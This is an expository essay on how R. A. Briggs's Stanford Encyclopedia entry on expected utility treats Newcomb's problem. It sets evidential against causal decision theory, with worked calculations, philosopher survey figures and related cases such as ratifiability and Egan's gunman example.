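# R. A. Briggs on Expected Utility and Newcomb's Problem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy

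## What the entry covers and where Newcomb's problem appears in it

Expected utility theory is an account of how to choose rationally when one is uncertain what one's acts will lead to. Its rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability supposing one chooses the act. The philosopher R. A. Briggs explains the theory and the disputes around it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility*. The entry spends only a few paragraphs on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a person choosing between boxes whose contents depend on someone's earlier prediction of the choice. But the problem is important because Briggs uses it to distinguish two definitions of expected utility that lead to the same choice in most ordinary decisions.

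Briggs first published the entry in 2014, under the name Rachael Briggs, and revised it in 2019. Newcomb's problem appears in the same words and at the same point in three archived editions from before the revision, those of Summer 2015, Spring 2016 and Spring 2017.

The Spring 2017 edition has four parts. Briggs defines expected utility in section 1 and, in section 2, presents two kinds of argument for maximizing it. Long-run arguments rest on the laws of large numbers, which imply that over many independent repetitions of a gamble, the average gain per round will very probably be close to the gamble's expected value. Briggs doubts that this helps with choosing a career or a spouse, which people do a handful of times at most. The other arguments use representation theorems, which prove that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility for some probabilities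 and utilities. The axioms then need to be defended, and a person who chooses *as if* she had certain probabilities and utilities may not really have them.

Section 3 covers the counterexamples, including the Allais and Ellsberg paradoxes and the St. Petersburg game. Section 4 covers applications in the philosophy of religion, economics, ethics and epistemology, from Pascal's wager to the pricing of casino games. The ethics example shows what the theory is for. A doctor can prescribe a drug that will relieve a skin condition without curing it, or one of two other drugs. She knows that one of those two cures and the other kills, but not which is which. She should prescribe the safe drug, even though she knows that one of the alternatives would turn out better.

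Briggs treats expected utility theory as normative, a theory of how people should choose. Economists often use the same mathematics to describe how people do choose, or to predict their choices without making any claim about the psychology behind them. Briggs grants, citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that these predictions fail in many real situations. But a failed prediction does not settle how people should choose, since they may be choosing badly. Likewise, an experiment in which most people took one box in Newcomb's problem would not show that taking one box is rational.

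### The umbrella and the general formula

Briggs introduces the machinery with a long walk and an umbrella. The walker would rather not carry the umbrella on a dry day, but would rather have it than not if it rains. She has two acts available, taking the umbrella or leaving it at home. A state is a way the world might be that affects the outcome and lies outside her control, and here there are two: it rains, or it does not. An outcome is what she ends up with, and she cares about it for its own sake. With Briggs's numbers for the probabilities and utilities, the decision looks like this:

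| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered (utility 5) | dry but encumbered (utility 5) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (utility 0) | dry and unencumbered (utility 10) |

The general formula for the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all the outcomes o. U(o) is the utility of the outcome, and P_A(o) is its probability on the supposition that the agent chooses A. If the walker takes the umbrella, she is certain to end up dry but encumbered, so the expected utility of taking it is 1 × 5 = 5. If she leaves it, she has a 0.6 probability of getting wet and a 0.4 probability of a dry walk with her hands free, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take the umbrella.

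Briggs then changes the utilities to 4 for dry but encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and unencumbered. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home. The advice changes because the utility of carrying the umbrella was halfway between those of the worst and best outcomes, and is now only a third of the way up. With a 0.4 chance of dry weather, it has to be more than 0.4 of the way up for taking the umbrella to be the better choice. Utilities therefore have to represent the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't affect the advice, but changing the relative sizes of the gaps can reverse it.

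Briggs assumes that the acts, states and outcomes in the table each form a partition, a division of the possibilities into cases of which exactly one holds. Briggs also assumes for now that an act and a state together determine a single outcome. Acts and states must be logically independent, meaning that no state rules out any act. For example, the walker can take or leave her umbrella in either sort of weather.

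That last requirement still allows a state to be far more likely with one act than with the other. In the umbrella example, the probability of rain is 0.6 whether or not she takes the umbrella, so one can fill in P_A(o) without asking what "on the supposition that the agent chooses A" means. In Newcomb's problem, one has to interpret that phrase before filling in P_A(o).

### The two boxes

A predictor gives you a closed box containing either $1 million or nothing, and offers you an open box containing $1,000. You can keep only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). The predictor has already predicted your choice, and she put $1 million in the closed box if she thought you would one-box or left it empty if she thought you would two-box.

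Her predictions are 90% accurate, and Briggs says exactly what that means. Given that she predicts one-boxing, the probability that you one-box is 90%, and given that she predicts two-boxing, the probability that you two-box is 90%. The figure is thus the probability of a choice given a prediction. The payoffs are:

| | $1 million in the closed box | Nothing in the closed box |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
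| Two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The table has the same form as the one for the umbrella. Like the weather, the contents of the closed box affect what you get but are outside your control when you choose. Because the predictor sometimes errs, all four cells are possible, so the acts and states are logically independent, as the framework requires. But unlike umbrellas and rain, your choice and the contents of the box are strongly correlated, since the closed box usually contains $1 million for people who one-box and nothing for people who two-box.

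Comparing the outcomes in each column gives an argument for two-boxing. Whatever is in the closed box, taking the open one as well leaves you $1,000 richer. Two-boxing therefore dominates one-boxing, meaning it gives a better outcome in every state. This argument doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, and its only assumption about utility is that more money is better. The argument for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who walks away with $1 million is a one-boxer.

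Philosophers had known the puzzle for 45 years when the entry first appeared. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) recount in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that the physicist William Newcomb devised it and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it to philosophers. In *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, Nozick (1969) asks the reader to imagine a being who has never, as far as she knows, made a wrong prediction about her choices, and whose prediction this time is almost certainly correct. Briggs's predictor is less reliable and is wrong one time in ten. This gives readers a definite probability to calculate with and keeps the puzzle from seeming to depend on near-perfect foresight.

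### An objection to a definition

Briggs puts Newcomb's problem in section 1.1, "Conditional Probabilities", not in section 3 with the counterexamples, where a reader might look for it. It comes before the discussion of utility and well before any argument for or against the theory.

Section 1.1 explains the term P_A(o), the probability of an outcome *on the supposition* that the agent chooses a certain act. Briggs observes that the formalism works whether this probability is the agent's own degree of belief, an objective chance, or the degree of belief that her evidence warrants. Briggs then reports two accounts of what it means for an outcome to have a probability on that supposition. Evidential decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, use the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act, which leads them to one-box. Causal decision theorists, building on a proposal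 by Leonard Savage, use the unconditional probabilities of the states together with what the act would bring about in each, which leads them to two-box. Newcomb's problem appears between the two accounts, as Nozick's objection to Jeffrey's.

So in Briggs's presentation, the problem counts against one way of completing the formula, not the formula itself. A reader convinced that two-boxing is right can keep maximizing expected utility under the causal definition, and a reader convinced that one-boxing is right can do so under the evidential definition.

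In section 3, Briggs sorts examples by what they would show about the theory. Some suggest that a person can be rational without maximizing expected utility, others that she can maximize it and still be irrational, and at least one that the theory requires a preference that reason seems to forbid. If Jeffrey's definition of P_A(o) were the only one available, Newcomb's problem would belong in the last group, at least for anyone who finds the dominance argument convincing, because the theory would require her to one-box when reason seemed to forbid it. It is not on the list because there is a second definition under which the theory recommends two-boxing. Switching definitions doesn't resolve the Allais paradox, because the odds in its lotteries have no connection with the choice.

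Nozick's essay instead presents Newcomb's problem as a conflict between the two principles in its title, maximizing expected utility and dominance. By the time of Briggs's entry, causal decision theory had defined expected utility in a way that agrees with dominance in this case, and the dispute was now over how to define expected utility.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's later companion entry on rivals to expected utility, follows the same division. It lists four major challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk-aversion. Newcomb's problem is not among them. It could hardly arise there, because the entry calculates an act's expected utility from probabilities of events that are not conditional on the act, and so in effect adopts Savage's approach before discussing the challenges.

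### How philosophers divide

Philosophers do not agree about the boxes. Nozick tried the problem on many friends and students, and nearly all of them thought the right choice was obvious. But they "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", he wrote in a passage quoted in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and many on each side thought the other side silly. When Martin Gardner presented the puzzle in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, readers' letters ran 5 to 2 in favour of one box. Newcomb himself was a one-boxer. The novelist Isaac Asimov wrote in to say he would take both boxes, to assert his free will against the predictor. People who write to a magazine are not a representative sample, but the letters show that the $1 million appeals strongly to people outside philosophy departments.

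Better figures for the profession come from a survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions, which Bourget and Chalmers summarize in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% of those who answered the question on Newcomb's problem accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards one box, and 30.8% gave some other response. (The shares add up to 101% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) These percentages leave out the 714 respondents, 40% of the total, who skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

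Specialists favor two-boxing by a much wider margin. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* breaks the answers down by field, and of the 48 decision theorists, 73% chose two boxes and 21% chose one, or roughly 35 people against ten. The group is small, and people who find dominance reasoning compelling may be more likely to take up decision theory. Still, a majority that large among the people who work on the problem helps to explain how Briggs can relay Nozick's complaint that Jeffrey's definition gives "strange results" without arguing that one-boxing is a mistake.

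## Evidential expected utility and the verdict for one box

The definition that Nozick complained about comes from Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, which first appeared in 1965. Jeffrey fills in P_A(o) with the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the act:

P_A(o) = P(A and o) / P(A).

The conditional probability of o given A is the share of the possibilities in which you choose A where o happens too, with each possibility weighted by how probable you think it is. This ratio does not distinguish an outcome that A causes from one that merely tends to go with A.

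Expected utility computed this way is called evidential expected utility. In *Decision*, a later chapter on the same theory, Jeffrey calls it the desirability of an act, though he also applies it to many things other than acts. For example, you can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that you can't affect the weather. In effect, you prefer the news that it will be sunny. An act is a proposition like any other, except that you can make it true. Philosophers therefore also call evidential expected utility news value, and the act with the highest news value is the one you would be happiest to learn you were going to choose.

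Evidential expected utility is a good guide to action in ordinary cases. Take a student who reasons that she will have more fun if she doesn't study, whether she passes her exam or fails it, and concludes that she shouldn't study. She forgets that studying makes her more likely to pass. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she hasn't, and failing is worth −8 if she has studied and −2 if she hasn't. Studying then has an evidential expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. So she should study, and she can work this out without using the notion of a cause, which philosophers have found hard to define. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of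 Decision*, Jeffrey wanted his system to do this.

### The verdict in dollars

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is good news because it is evidence that the closed box contains $1 million. Suppose that each dollar is worth the same to you, and that the million is 90% likely given that you one-box and 10% likely given that you two-box. Then

EU(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

EU(two-box) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

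Evidential expected utility would favor one-boxing even if the predictor were right only 50.1% of the time, whichever way people chose. Taking the second box adds a certain $1,000, but it lowers the expected payoff from the other box by $1 million times the drop in the probability that the million is there. One-boxing therefore has the higher expected utility whenever that drop is greater than 0.001, a threshold that Jeffrey also gives.

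However, the 90% in these sums is not the 90% in Briggs's version of the problem, which is the probability of a choice given a prediction. Jeffrey's formula needs the converse, the share of one-boxers whom the predictor expected to one-box. Some philosophers avoid the difficulty by defining reliability as the probability of the right prediction given the act, as do Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, and Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*. Briggs doesn't, and to get from one figure to the other one needs Bayes' theorem, the rule for turning a conditional probability around. Let q be the probability, before you take your own choice into account, that the predictor predicted one-boxing. Then

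P(million | one-box) = 0.9q / (0.9q + 0.1(1 − q))

P(million | two-box) = 0.1q / (0.1q + 0.9(1 − q)).

Briggs doesn't give a value for q, and the results depend on it:

| q | Million, given one-boxing | Million, given two-boxing | EU of one-boxing | EU of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.001% | $899 | $1,011 |
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.11% | $83,333 | $2,121 |
| 50% | 90% | 10% | $900,000 | $101,000 |
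| 99% | 99.9% | 91.7% | $998,879 | $917,667 |
| 99.99% | 99.999% | 99.91% | $999,989 | $1,000,101 |

We can check the 1% row by imagining 10,000 people. The predictor expects 100 of them to one-box, and 90 do. She expects the other 9,900 to two-box, but 990 of them one-box anyway. So only 90 of the 1,080 one-boxers find $1 million, even though 90% of her predictions of each kind are correct. Briggs writes that the million is highly probable given that you one-box, but this doesn't follow from the 90% accuracy alone.

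The verdict for one box depends much less on q than the figure of $900,000 does. The difference between the two conditional probabilities is 0.8q(1 − q) / (0.09 + 0.64q(1 − q)), which is greater than 0.001 as long as q is between about 0.011% and 99.989%. Outside that range, you are already so sure what is in the closed box that your choice gives you hardly any more evidence about it, and the extra $1,000 makes the expected utility of taking both boxes higher.

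### Probabilities for your own acts

The denominator of Jeffrey's ratio is the probability that you choose A, so you need to have that probability while you are still deciding. Briggs reports an objection from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, who hold that when you are freely deciding whether to do something, you shouldn't take into account your beliefs about whether you will do it. If they are right, you have no probability of choosing A, and the ratio is undefined.

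The objection applies to more than Jeffrey's formula. If Briggs's 90% is one of your own degrees of belief, and you have a value for q, you already have a probability for your own act. Your probability of one-boxing is 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q), which is 50% when q is 50% and always between 10% and 90%.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, thinks that a deliberating agent may have probabilities for her own acts. One reason to doubt this is that decision theorists often measure a person's probabilities by the bets she would accept, and a bet on her own act gives her a new reason to perform or avoid it. The bet therefore interferes with the probability it is meant to measure, much as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid around it. But this is a problem with measuring by bets, and the agent may still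 have the probability.

In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) discusses a case in which ignoring the probabilities of your own acts would be a mistake. You have a gun aimed at a king whose death would be a good thing, but if you shoot and miss, he will have you tortured. In your population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake. Of the people with the lesion, 70% have the nerve to shoot, against 10% of the rest, so 75% of those who shoot have the lesion and miss. Noticing that you are leaning towards shooting therefore gives you evidence that you would miss, and you would be ignoring that evidence if you refused to form any opinion about what you were going to do. This is a good answer to the claim that act probabilities have no place in deliberation, although it doesn't show that they should have the role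 Jeffrey gives them.

### Jeffrey's change of mind

Jeffrey himself eventually accepted Nozick's complaint. Skyrms writes that Newcomb's problem and similar examples convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential expected utility is not always the one to choose. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey added a requirement he called ratifiability. A decision is ratifiable if the chosen act still looks best by the probabilities you would have once you had finally decided on it.

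If you have settled on one-boxing, you think the million is 90% likely to be there. With that probability fixed, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $901,000, so you would want to switch. If you have settled on two-boxing, you think the million is 10% likely to be there. Two-boxing is then worth $101,000 and one-boxing $100,000, so you would stay with your decision, which makes two-boxing the only ratifiable choice.

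Briggs cites the 1983 edition as Jeffrey's endorsement of evidential decision theory, and explains Jeffrey's definition without mentioning ratifiability. The definition does imply one-boxing, as Briggs argues, but the theory Jeffrey held in 1983 included ratifiability and recommended two boxes.

The amended theory is probably no longer purely evidential. Skyrms points out that defining ratifiability precisely requires saying which states lie outside the agent's influence, and that takes causal judgment. After making that judgment, it is simpler to maximize causal expected utility directly. The ratifiability requirement also has trouble with people who might not carry out their decisions. If you might decide on one act and perform the other, the act can still be evidence about the state after you have decided. Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability broke down in certain cases.

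By then Jeffrey had come to doubt that Newcomb problems are decisions at all. Normally, he argues, the probabilities of the outcomes given each act stay fixed while you deliberate, and only the probability of the act changes. Newcomb problems also specify the probabilities of the acts given the states, and the two sets of probabilities together determine the odds of each act. If both sets put the predictor's accuracy at 90%, those odds are even. The familiar expected values of $900,000 and $101,000, combined with Briggs's stipulation about accuracy, therefore describe someone who is undecided and can't decide without giving up one of the stipulated figures. Jeffrey compares the problem to Escher's picture of a staircase that climbs endlessly in a loop.

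Joyce disagrees with this. He argues, as *Causal Decision Theory* reports, that an agent who regards herself as free can see her decision as the cause of her act, whatever correlations held beforehand. Her decision is then new evidence about what she will do, and she needn't keep the odds she started with.

### The argument from riches

The Spring 2017 edition leaves out the best-known argument for one-boxing, which appeals to money rather than to a choice's value as news. The argument is that one-boxers predictably end up richer than two-boxers, which makes it hard to see two-boxing as the smart choice.

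Gallow presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who took one box on a game show, and Chloe, who took two. Erica grants that a single two-boxer may get lucky, but she considers how people with the same options, beliefs and desires do when they face the choice repeatedly. If the predictor is right about 90% of each group, then with the payoffs in Briggs's table one-boxers average close to $900,000 a round and two-boxers close to $101,000. In Erica's view, whatever is rational to do once is rational to do repeatedly, and it can't be rational to choose to be poorer. These averages are the same as the evidential expected utilities, so her argument gives a reason to care about evidential expected utility that doesn't depend on wanting good news.

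The causal decision theorist replies that one-boxers leave richer because they had better opportunities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares them to people who fly business class, who are richer than people who fly economy, though buying a business-class ticket won't make you rich. Likewise, most one-boxers were choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and most two-boxers between nothing and $1,000.

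Chloe supports this reply with another round of the game, in which contestants take either the left-hand cup or both, and the cups are transparent. The right-hand cup always holds $10, and the left-hand one holds $100 if the predictor expected the contestant to take it alone. Another contestant, Fred, sees $100 on the left and takes only that. Erica sees an empty cup on the left and can get only $10. Fred ends up richer, but Erica agrees that he was silly to leave the $10. So being richer doesn't always show that someone chose better.

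Erica answers that she and Fred could see different things, whereas she and Chloe had the same evidence when they chose their boxes. They disagree about what must be equal for a comparison of riches to be fair. Two-boxers do badly compared with one-boxers who have the same evidence, but they are always $1,000 ahead of one-boxers who face the same box contents. Erica suggests that she makes her own opportunities by one-boxing, but Chloe points out that the predictor could make the predictions for every round before the first one began.

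Chloe has trouble saying how to equalize the opportunities, though. She would like to compare one-boxers and two-boxers over a series of rounds in which the million is there equally often, but it is unclear how often that should be. The probability of the million depends on how likely you are to two-box, falling from 90% if you are sure to take one box to 10% if you are sure to take both. In the end she compares people by the wealth their choices create, not the wealth they end up with. By that measure one-boxers lose, because they needlessly leave money behind.

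The same measure commits Chloe to an uncomfortable choice in another case. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing otherwise, and the predictor is again 90% reliable. People who take Y get $20 but would have averaged $90 from X, so they forgo $70. People who take X average $10 but would have got $20 from Y, so they forgo only $10. Chloe therefore takes X and on average makes half as much as Erica, who takes Y. She concludes that rational people can predictably end up worse off. Her position is consistent, but anyone who thinks the point of choosing well is to get more of what one wants will find it hard to accept.

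Greene takes the riches argument seriously but denies that it vindicates evidential decision theory. If both boxes are transparent and the predictor is as accurate as before, someone who follows Jeffrey's formula and sees $1 million has nothing more to learn from her choice, so she takes both boxes. The predictor usually foresees this and leaves out the $1 million. In this version, evidential decision theorists end up as poor as causal ones. The case for one-boxing also disappears in the extreme rows of the table above, where you are nearly certain what the box contains.

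Greene is just as critical of the causal side. Causal decision theorists sometimes complain that the predictor rewards irrationality, but the predictor rewards everyone she expects to one-box, whatever their reasons. Greene thinks that if two-boxing is rational, its defenders should accept that rational people do worse in this problem.

Greene proposes treating the problem as an experiment and asking what it should vary. If it varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, two-boxing yields $1,000 more. If it varies the theory by which people decide, starting from a time before the prediction, then people who follow a one-boxing theory usually get the million, whether the boxes are closed or transparent. Greene calls a theory chosen for its results in this way "success-first". Such a theory wouldn't recommend acting on every correlation. If smoking and cancer were correlated only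 because some condition caused both, neither deciding to quit nor following a theory that recommends quitting would prevent cancer, so a person who enjoyed smoking should carry on.

Greene finds no existing theory that fully meets his standard. Under Edward McClennen's theory, for example, people should stick to plans they made earlier, but in the usual version of Newcomb's problem you first hear of the prediction when the boxes are already in front of you, so you have no plan to follow. Your theory also can't have affected a prediction that someone made before you were born, and Greene sets such cases aside as tests of something other than your rationality. A two-boxer can also agree with him about which theories are beneficial to have and still ask why she should give up $1,000 when the closed box is already either full or empty.

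## Causal expected utility and the verdict for two boxes

Causal decision theorists define expected utility so that choosing one box or two makes no difference to how probable the $1 million is. Their definition comes from Savage, who published it in 1954, several years before Newcomb devised his puzzle. As Briggs presents it, the probability of an outcome on the supposition that you choose A is

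P_A(o) = Σ P(s) · f_{A,s}(o),

where the sum runs over the states s. P(s) is the probability of the state, not conditional on any act. The function f works like a switch: it equals 1 if doing A in state s results in outcome o, and 0 if it doesn't. So you find the states in which A would lead to o and add up their probabilities. For example, if the walker leaves her umbrella at home, she gets wet in the rain and stays dry otherwise, so her probability of getting wet is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

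Spohn and Levi's objection to Jeffrey doesn't apply here, because the formula doesn't use the probability of the act. You may have a probability for your own act, but you don't need one to calculate the act's expected utility.

Now let x be your probability that the closed box contains $1 million. Savage's formula gives

EU(one-box) = x · U($1,000,000) + (1 − x) · U($0)

EU(two-box) = x · U($1,001,000) + (1 − x) · U($1,000).

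Subtracting the first line from the second leaves

x · [U($1,001,000) − U($1,000,000)] + (1 − x) · [U($1,000) − U($0)].

Both brackets are positive for anyone who prefers more money to less, and x and 1 − x can't both be zero, so two-boxing has the higher expected utility whatever x is. If each dollar is worth the same to you, the gap is always $1,000. At x = 50%, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. At x = 1%, they are worth $10,000 and $11,000. If money matters less to you the richer you are, the gap narrows as x rises but stays above zero.

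Each of the two brackets compares the acts within one column of the payoff table, as the dominance argument does. Whenever one act dominates another, all such brackets are positive, so the dominating act has the higher expected utility under Savage's formula, whatever the probabilities of those states. This removes the conflict Nozick found between dominance and maximizing expected utility.

The chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* in Schwarz's textbook illustrates the dominance argument with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the closed box and wants you to do well. Whether the box is empty or full, she will advise you to take both boxes. You can follow this advice without hearing it, even if you have no such friend.

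### The choice of states

Savage's formula always agrees with dominance, so it goes wrong where dominance does. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells describe an extortionist who approaches a moviegoer in a parking lot and credibly threatens to smash her windshield unless she pays him $10. Suppose she considers two states, one in which she returns to a broken windshield and one in which she returns to an intact one. In each state she is $10 better off if she hasn't paid, so not paying dominates paying. But a new windshield costs $1,000, and she should obviously pay. Her mistake is to treat the condition of the windshield as settled when it depends on what she does.

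Newcomb's problem can go wrong in a similar way. Instead of asking what is in the closed box, we can ask whether the predictor is right:

| | Prediction correct (probability 0.9) | Prediction incorrect (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-box | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

These are the same four outcomes, but neither act now dominates the other. Savage's formula gives

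EU(one-box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

EU(two-box) = 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000.

The causal formula favors one-boxing, with the same figures as the evidential calculation for a 90% reliable predictor. The 0.9 comes from Briggs's description of the predictor. Since both kinds of prediction are 90% accurate, the predictor is right 90% of the time overall, regardless of how often she makes each kind.

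The new states, in which the predictor is either right or wrong, meet all the formal requirements in the Spring 2017 edition. Exactly one of them holds, neither rules out either act, and each act has a single outcome in each state. But the informal description of states as "things outside the decision-maker's control" disqualifies them, because you can control whether the prediction comes true, even though you can't control what it was. If the closed box contains $1 million, the predictor expected you to take one box, and you can make her wrong by taking two. Briggs's proof holds whatever the probability that the box contains the million, but it depends on treating the contents of the box as the states.

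The formula itself doesn't mention causes, so the causal part of the theory is in the choice of states. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* presents the two theories as using the same formula, the sum of each outcome's utility times the probability of its state. The theories differ over which states they allow. A causal theorist requires states that the act doesn't influence, and an evidential theorist requires states whose probability is the same whichever act you choose. Each side thinks the other makes the mistake of the student who decides not to study because she will have more fun that way whether she passes or fails.

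The extortionist example shows that everyone needs some restriction on states before relying on dominance. The requirement that the act not influence the state gives the right answer in that example, and it wasn't invented for Newcomb's problem. This is a reply to a one-boxer who complains that the causal theorist has chosen the states to get the answer she wants. It doesn't settle the dispute, though, because the evidential requirement also implies that the moviegoer should pay.

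### Counterfactuals and chances

Some causal theorists avoid the difficulty by asking what each act would bring about. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed this to David Lewis in a letter of May 1972, soon after learning of Newcomb's problem. In the letter, published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*, he defines expected utility using the probability of a counterfactual, a conditional of the form "if I were to do A, o would happen". An act can be evidence for a desirable state without helping to bring it about, and Stalnaker writes that "only an ostrich" would count such evidence as a reason to act.

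Gibbard and Harper (1981) developed the proposal in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing would get you $1 million only if the million is already in the box, so the probability of that counterfactual is x. Two-boxing would get you $1,001,000 in the same circumstances, so the probability of that counterfactual is also x, and the sums are the same as in Briggs's proof.

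This method also works with the troublesome states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal decision theory shows that if x is the probability that the prediction would be correct if you one-boxed, then 1 − x is the probability that it would be correct if you two-boxed. Using these probabilities in place of 0.9 restores the $1,000 advantage of two-boxing.

Causal theorists keep the past fixed when they evaluate counterfactuals about an act. They therefore rule out the reasoning that if you were to one-box, the predictor would have foreseen it and the million would be there. This reasons backwards from the act to what must have come before it. Someone at the edge of a cliff could reason in the same way that if she were to jump, she would be wearing a parachute, since she would never jump without one.

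Briggs reports that Lewis showed how to turn the counterfactual theory back into Savage's. Lewis's states are what he called dependency hypotheses, each of which is a complete account of how the things you care about depend, or fail to depend, on what you do now. In the simplest cases, a dependency hypothesis lists the outcome that each of your acts would have. For the boxes, two such lists matter:

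- One-boxing would get you $1,000,000, and two-boxing would get you $1,001,000.
- One-boxing would get you nothing, and two-boxing would get you $1,000.

The first dependency hypothesis is true if the million is in the closed box, and the second is true if it isn't. To find the probability that an act would lead to a certain outcome, you add up the probabilities of the dependency hypotheses on which it would, as Savage's formula does with states. "The prediction is correct" isn't a dependency hypothesis, because you can't tell from it what either act would get you.

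A third list is conceivable, on which one-boxing would get you $1,000,000 and two-boxing only $1,000. This would be true if your choice could change the earlier prediction. Stalnaker sets this possibility aside by assuming that causes don't work backwards. If you gave this list a probability y and divided the rest between the other two, two-boxing would be better by $1,000 − y × $1,000,000. So if you thought there was more than one chance in a thousand that your choice controlled the contents of the box, then according to causal decision theory, you should one-box. Some people may be drawn to one-boxing because they half suspect that their choice has this control, and they don't disagree with the causal theorist about how to choose.

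Stalnaker sees an advantage in being able to handle such mixed beliefs. He imagines a man who thinks it equally likely that smoking causes cancer and that a genetic disposition makes people prone to both smoking and cancer. The probability that he would get cancer if he smoked reflects the harm he thinks smoking might do, but not what smoking might indicate about his genes.

The simplest counterfactual theory fails when there is no fact about what an act would lead to. In Briggs's example, you offer me a bet: I win $100 if a coin lands heads and lose $100 if it lands tails. I refuse, and you never toss the coin. If I had taken the bet, I might have won and I might have lost, but it isn't true that I would have won, or that I would have lost.

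Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this problem with a worse bet. For $100 you can buy a ticket that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true, both counterfactuals have probability zero, so buying the ticket has an expected utility of zero. Keeping your money also has an expected utility of zero, so the theory permits you to buy a ticket that is certain to lose you at least $99.

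The remedy is to let f take values between 0 and 1. Briggs cites Lewis, Skyrms and the philosopher Howard Sobel, who suggest that f should be the objective chance of the outcome, given the act, if the state held. For a fair coin, each result then has a chance of one half, and Gallow's ticket has an expected value of −$99.50. The change doesn't affect Newcomb's problem, because the act and the contents of the box already determine what you get.

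### Evidence that an act will turn out badly

Briggs says that causal decision theory "gets around" the objections to Jeffrey's definition, and the Spring 2017 edition raises no objection to the causal definition. Andy Egan had published a well-known objection to it in 2007. He described people for whom choosing an act would be evidence that it would turn out badly. The gunman with the king in his sights comes from one of Egan's cases.

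Suppose killing the king is worth 10 to the gunman, missing and being tortured is worth −20, and putting the gun down is worth 0. If he starts with a 30% probability of having the lesion, the causal expected utility of shooting is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so according to causal decision theory he should shoot. But if he learns that he is going to shoot, that probability rises to 75%, and the expected utility becomes 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (−20) = −12.5. Egan thinks that shooting is plainly irrational and that causal decision theory is wrong to recommend it.

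Joyce and Frank Arntzenius reply that the gunman stops deliberating too early. According to *Causal Decision Theory*, they think he should first use all the information freely available to him, including his own inclination to shoot. As he becomes more inclined to shoot, he becomes more confident that he has the lesion, and shooting looks worse. As he becomes less inclined, it looks better. With these numbers, he reaches a balance when he is one-third confident that he will shoot. His confidence that he has the lesion is then also one-third, and both options have an expected utility of zero.

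At that point the theory no longer requires him to shoot but still permits it. Whichever he does, he may regret it once he knows what he has chosen. Arntzenius counts this regret against the rationality of the choice, but Joyce does not. Ralph Wedgwood and Arif Ahmed object to both that deliberation should end in an option, not a set of probabilities. Joyce's reply removes the theory's worst problem, which was that it recommended shooting on the basis of a probability the gunman was about to abandon. However, anyone who shares Egan's judgment that the gunman must not shoot will still think the theory too permissive.

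Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help the gunman. If he settles on shooting, putting the gun down looks better, and if he settles on putting it down, shooting looks better. Where there is a ratifiable choice, it can be a poor one. Spencer and Wells borrow a case from Skyrms in which a reliable predictor has put money under three shells:

| Predicted choice | Under shell J | Under shell K | Under shell L |
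|---|---|---|---|
| J | $1 | $0 | $0 |
| K | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| L | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Someone who settles on K or L would rather have the other, so J is the only ratifiable choice. Yet people who choose J usually get $1, while people who choose K or L usually get $9.

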